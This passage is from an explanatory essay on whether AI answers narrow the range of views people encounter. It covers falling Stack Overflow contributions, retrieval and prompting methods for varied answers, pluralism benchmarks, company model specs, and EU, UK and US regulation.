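Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, provides some of the clearest evidence that contributions can fall. A 2026 article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (roughly, "AI is eating up the internet, but we're running out of things to feed it"), reports that monthly questions fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The article also gives more than 200,000 as the monthly figure for the site's peak in 2014. If the decline began before ChatGPT, AI is responsible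 for less of it.

The site's losses seem to go beyond questions it had already answered, which it could lose without harm. The article also describes a study that followed 24,304 active contributors for 17 months after ChatGPT's release. The most skilled and respected were more likely to leave. The share of questions without an answer rose from 19.9% to 25.7%, and genuine contributions fell by about 35%.

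Programming may be an extreme case, because chatbots are good at it and Stack Overflow relies on volunteers. Some publishers rely on advertising or subscriptions instead. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) reports that websites lose visitors and revenue when AI tools take their content without sending readers back. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by more than a third on the searches where they appeared.

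We can't tell from those lost visits how much less publishers will write, which probably depends on who pays for the writing. A nuclear regulator publishes safety reports because the law requires it, and a campaign group publishes them to win support, so both may continue with few readers. But an independent specialist who depends on advertising may have to stop. The range of views could then narrow towards those of organisations that can afford to publish for free.

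The decline may also have a limit. Biologists and anthropologists have long studied a puzzle called Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run, because copied information goes out of date when too few people learn for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) simulates people who can also copy from an AI system. The paradox remained until people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. Some programmers already do something similar. According to 凤凰网, about 35% of developers say they sometimes visit Stack Overflow to fix or understand problems that AI caused.

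### What recent trends do to the prediction

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. But the diversity of claims in AI answers mostly rose across releases up to 2025. In Peterson's model, that would mean AI samples now include more uncommon information, so each person who relies on them contributes less to the narrowing.

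But more people are relying on AI too, so researchers quoted by the University of Copenhagen still warn of a growing risk. Suppose AI answers leave out half of the rare ideas and supply 20% of what people learn. People would then encounter 10% fewer rare ideas overall. If better models leave out only a quarter but supply 60% of what people learn, the loss rises to 15%.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people stop contributing because the AI's advice is good, so better answers could worsen the problem it describes while easing the one Peterson describes. The losses at Stack Overflow fit this model better than Peterson's account, since programmers had little reason to leave for a chatbot that couldn't help them.

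## What would keep more than one view in front of the reader?

Developers can bring more views into an AI answer when the search tool selects pages, when the model writes, or when the screen displays the result. Most of the remedies below did better than ordinary methods in tests, but those tests mostly used jokes, survey responses and short arguments. Researchers have rarely checked whether readers understood a dispute better afterwards. Company rules and laws can encourage developers to use these remedies, but someone still has to decide which views belong in the answer.

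### Picking pages that differ

A search tool that simply takes the most relevant pages may end up with several versions of the same one. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, takes off points for repetition. It picks pages one at a time and gives each remaining page a score:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity

- Relevance is how well the page matches the question, from 0 to 1.
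- Similarity is how closely the page resembles the most similar page already picked, also from 0 to 1.
- λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. At 1, only relevance counts.

Suppose a search tool must choose two of three pages on "is nuclear power safe?", with λ at 0.5. It picks the regulator's page first because that page has the highest relevance, 0.90, and no page has been picked yet to compare it with. It then chooses between the other two.

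| Page | Relevance | Similarity to the regulator's page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story that rewrites the regulator's press release | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.425 − 0.475 = −0.05 |
| Report by a residents' group | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.350 − 0.150 = 0.20 |

The residents' report wins, although the news story is more relevant. If the developer had set λ above about 0.81, the news story would have won.

MMR can also help when nobody disagrees about the answer. In *Generating Code with the Help of Retrieved Template Functions* (2021), a model wrote computer code from retrieved examples. Its score for overlap with the correct code rose from 9.66 to 11.87 out of 100 when MMR was used to choose the examples.

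The method's weakness is that it measures similarity of text, not of opinion. Suppose a fourth page quotes the regulator line by line and rebuts each claim. Its relevance might be 0.88 and its similarity to the regulator's page 0.90, for a score of −0.01. It would rank below the residents' report even though it disagrees with the regulator most directly.

Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, trained a small program to pick texts for the views they add. They used collections in which each text was already labelled by viewpoint. The program compared candidates for the same half-finished selection and learned which ones would add a missing view. After training, it worked without the labels.

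One question was how people differ in their perceptions of corruption in institutions. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 770 words), MMR found three of the four labelled views but missed the people who saw no corruption, while the new program found all four. Its average gain across four collections was small, at most 4.7 percentage points over the best alternative. The texts were survey responses and short arguments, which are much tidier than web pages. The score also measures only what the program selected, and a model may not use a page it receives.

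Neither method can pick a page that the search never found. *DIVERGE* (2026) deals with this by having a model turn an answer written from one viewpoint into a new search query. In another step, a model rewrites an answer to prioritize a chosen viewpoint, with instructions to correct doubtful statements and add no new factual claims. The ban on new claims guards against invention, but it also prevents the rewrite from adding evidence that the original answer lacked. Every extra viewpoint requires more searches and model calls, which make the answer slower and more expensive.

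### Asking for several answers at once

Even when given varied pages, a model may write only the most typical answer, partly because the people whose ratings are used to train it tend to prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes prompting the model for five responses with their probabilities, which can produce more varied answers without retraining. The prompt can also request unusual responses by requiring every probability to be below 10%.

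In creative writing, this method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, as measured with embeddings. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
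| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For poems and stories, the probabilities account for most of the gain. For jokes, a plain list did almost as well.

The method also helped with 40 factual questions that have many right answers, such as "Name a US state". Ordinary prompts kept producing the same few answers, including California and Texas. Asking for probabilities produced more of the valid answers, and nearly all the answers were still correct.

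*No Single Best Model for Diversity* found no such benefit from asking for probabilities on its own simple questions. Asking for probabilities as well as a full list lowered the coverage of GPT-4o's first 50 answers from 90% to 84% and made little difference for a small Llama model. For facts, then, asking for more answers may matter more than asking for probabilities.

Verbalized sampling can lower the quality of responses. *Verbalized Sampling* reported a drop that was smaller for larger models, and more elaborate versions of the prompt avoided it. But when *Creative Priming* (2026) tested the method on newer models, quality scores fell from 89.7 to 85.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. The same study also tried giving the model a different creative starting point each time. This scored higher for quality than ordinary requests on all four models tested,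 but the responses were less varied than with verbalized sampling.

We can learn little from these experiments about political or scientific disputes. A chatbot could write five answers about nuclear power without showing them to the reader and then combine them, but it would have to generate several times as much text. If it displayed a probability for each answer, readers could easily misunderstand the numbers. "Unsafe: 20%" might look like a one-in-five chance of disaster, or the share of engineers who are worried, when it is only the model's estimate of how likely it was to write that answer.

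### Three standards for a fair answer

Developers also need to decide what a varied answer should look like. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three standards:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
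- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot "Should voting be compulsory?" in a country where 50% of the public would answer "yes", 40% "no" and 10% "unsure".

| Standard | What the 100 people read |
|---|---|
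| Overton | Everyone reads the case for compulsory voting, the case against it, and the case for milder measures such as a public holiday on election day. |
| Steerable | Those who ask for a civil libertarian's view read an argument against compulsion. Those who ask for a trade unionist's view read what a trade unionist might say. |
| Distributional | 50 people read "yes", 40 read "no" and 10 read that it is hard to say. |

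Only the Overton answer shows every reader several views. The distributional model preserves the variety of views in the population, but each person still reads one opinion and can't tell that a neighbour got another. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, such as when researchers test a survey before sending it to real people.

Distributional pluralism is also hard to achieve. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe a distribution but fail to produce answers that match it. One of its prompts told a model that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target. A chatbot might therefore report correctly that 40% of the public oppose compulsory voting and still answer "yes" almost every time it is asked whether voting should be compulsory.

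Steerable pluralism, in which a chatbot answers from a perspective the reader requests, suits readers who know which perspective they are missing. It can also produce caricatures, because members of a group, such as trade unionists, disagree with one another about voting. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe.

Preference training may already move models somewhat closer to the Overton standard. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined the loss of variety that earlier research had found after such training. It attributes much of the loss to models leaving out irrelevant or unhelpful material and giving longer answers, which combine what the original model would have spread over several. Readers lose little from these changes and may gain from them.

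Developers can also train models directly to meet the standard. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to include several views covered more of them, and more accurately, than a model only prompted to do so. It also beat an earlier system that adds modules for different communities. The result held when the researchers changed the program that checked whether an answer contained a given view.

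### How many views do models represent?

For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans whether they could find their own opinions in a model's answers. The sample matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant wrote down their view on three of 60 questions, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

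A program sorted people into groups with similar votes and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for each question is then simple:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters. If the answer covered stricter laws, which about 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which about 5% supported, its weighted score would be 0.66.

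The eight models' average scores across all the questions ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. An answer that covered one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which suggests that a typical question had about six viewpoints. The models therefore covered a little over two out of six.

The answers may still have included the other four. An answer can state an argument correctly in one sentence and yet disappoint the people who believe it. Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents them, so their average rating seldom reaches 4.

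Repeating such a survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on some of the questions. Its ranking of the models closely matched the human ranking (a correlation of 0.88). This makes later models cheaper to test, though a model used as a judge could miss the same views as the models it judges.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, another benchmark, splits what people wrote in real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them appear in a model's answer. Models covered fewer of these claims when the user revealed a belief. A model could therefore do well on a test with neutral questions and still give a narrower answer to someone who writes "I think nuclear power is reckless. Is it safe?"

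*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests simpler skills that a fair summary depends on: counting the opinions in a text, matching those that agree, and telling support from opposition. Models often counted too many opinions, and they misread arguments that concede a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion. Much of the benchmark's material comes from Reddit, and some comments have little to do with the opinions they are supposed to express.

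A model can seem neutral without covering many views, because a bland centrist answer may offend nobody and still omit most of the arguments. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores for seven models on 15 questions with separate ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be chance, but it suggests that developers should measure coverage and neutrality separately.

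### Putting the disagreement on the screen

Links beside an answer give readers a way to reach other views, but most readers don't use them, and citations can make people trust an answer without checking it. The page can instead show the disagreement before anyone clicks. For the fictional Northbank power station, a search page could replace its single sentence with three short entries:

- **Regulator:** radiation is well below the legal limit, according to the operator's measurements.
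- **University study:** childhood leukaemia was slightly more common nearby, but there were few cases and no known cause.
- **Residents' group:** the operator took three months to report a leak, so someone independent should take the measurements.

A list of answers with named sources takes about as much space as a balanced paragraph, and it lets readers see who is making each claim. It wouldn't help with a question that has one agreed answer, and it could create a false balance if one answer had far better evidence than the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has, but they note that language models struggle to express this reliably.

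The space given to each side also matters. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, a short caveat did little to balance readers' beliefs. Dividing the space more fairly doesn't have to annoy readers, because those in the experiments found broader answers no less useful.

Another option is to show several models' answers side by side. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of Poole-Dayan's eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.687, compared with 0.41 for the best single model. This is good evidence that some models can cover viewpoints that others miss. But readers would have to read eight answers to every question to get that benefit, and would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. Two or three well-chosen models might be more practical, although the 0.687 score doesn't show how much of the gain they would keep.

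Software could compare views for the reader. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak) describes a system in which several model "agents", which can have different personas, work on a task together while a moderator summarises their discussion. The summary saves time, but it is still one text written by one model, and the moderator can leave out a minority view that an agent raised. Readers would be better protected if they could also read the full discussion.

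### What companies say about contested questions

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's post about the February 2025 version, says that models should give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists several of that version's rules, including assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The rule about presenting perspectives is close to steerable pluralism.

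In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear on disputed questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that followed both would presumably tell a reader that specialists disagree, even if the reader hadn't asked.

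The new values may not change answers much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two latest versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For disputed questions, the difficult part is deciding how many views to include and how much space each deserves, and a general commitment to human agency doesn't settle either.

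Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for its model Claude, puts more weight on character and virtue than on rules, according to Mowshowitz. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of Claude's answers on politics that uses pairs of requests from opposite sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. A model grades whether both requests got the same quality of help, whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether Claude refused either request.

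Checking for equal help is a good safeguard against favouritism, but each reader sees only one answer from a pair. Two equally one-sided essays would pass that check, and each reader would still get one side. The check for opposing views is therefore more relevant here. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using about 500 prompts with different political slants. Among other faults, it checks for answers that cover one side of a dispute more fully than the other.

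Companies choose the questions and graders in these tests and can change their rules whenever they like, so outside benchmarks are a useful check.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online services with at least 45 million users in the EU. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web. They point out that the EU's AI Act describes chatbots that search websites and combine the results into a single output as a way of providing a search engine.

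They go further and argue that ChatGPT serves the same purpose when it answers from its training alone. This claim is harder to defend, because the model doesn't search any websites in that case.

ChatGPT's search feature is large enough for the strictest duties, with an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. But those duties apply only after the European Commission formally designates a service, and it had not designated ChatGPT when Lorente and Gardhouse published their article in February 2026. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so the duties already cover the service in which AI Overviews appear.

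Under the DSA, a designated company has to assess the risks its service creates for society and take steps to reduce them. Lorente and Gardhouse list four kinds of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to democratic processes and harm to public health. The rights include media freedom and pluralism. If AI answers sent nearly all their readers to a few large publishers, a company might have to examine the problem and change the design of its service. The DSA doesn't require any particular answer to contain more than one view, and regulators would find such a rule very hard to enforce across billions of answers.

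Media pluralism also depends on who can afford to publish. This was one concern of a study that Germany's state media authorities commissioned. Its lead researcher, Dirk Lewandowski, presented early findings at a conference in September 2025. Bruns (2025), in *Working through the Impacts of AI on / in / via Search*, reports that Lewandowski expected that publishers who depend on visitors would lose money. Publishers with other funding may try to gain influence by getting more of their material into AI answers.

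Lewandowski also pointed out that a search company becomes liable for what its AI answers say, because the company now creates the text. Liability could make companies more careful about facts, but it might also encourage them to refuse difficult questions or answer them vaguely.

In October 2025, Britain's competition regulator gave Google a special status in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for how the company treats users and publishers. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini app. Such rules could help smaller publishers stay visible, though they are meant to ensure fair dealing between businesses rather than a balance of opinions.

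A general duty of balance would face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In a 2024 case about social networks, the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to improve the balance of views. The government has more freedom when it buys models. In July 2025 a presidential order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but it doesn't regulate how companies' public chatbots answer. A model could also meet a neutrality standard with bland answers that score badly for coverage.

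### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Any rule that asks for "the range of reasonable views" gives power to whoever defines "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The two tests can give different results. If a fifth of a country believed that the measles vaccine causes autism, the claim could pass the second test despite the evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions from above, but a developer would then be choosing the views again.

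Poole-Dayan and colleagues let the participants' own votes define the viewpoints, which takes much of the choice away from AI companies. But all their participants lived in the United States, and a Japanese panel would probably have produced a different set of opinions on gun control. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that a benchmark should name the population it represents and record who judged each view to be reasonable. Small minorities are also difficult to score, because the unweighted score gives a view with 1% support the same importance as one with 61%, while the weighted score gives the 1% view almost none.

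The objection applies just as much to a chatbot that gives one answer, since its developers and raters have also influenced which view it presents, usually without telling the reader how. A published standard at least gives critics something specific to challenge. But a list can mislead by seeming complete. Someone who reads "there are four main views on nuclear power" may conclude that there is no fifth, whereas a bare "yes" may leave them suspecting that other people disagree.

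A chatbot can reduce this risk by explaining where its list came from. A label such as "These are the positions of the parties in parliament" shows readers whose views they are seeing and lets them think of groups that have no seats. The chatbot can also use different tests to decide which views to include for different parts of a question. A claim about how many deaths nuclear power causes should need evidence, however popular it is. The opinions of people who would live with the risk of a disaster are a sensible place to start when the question is whether a small chance of one is worth taking.
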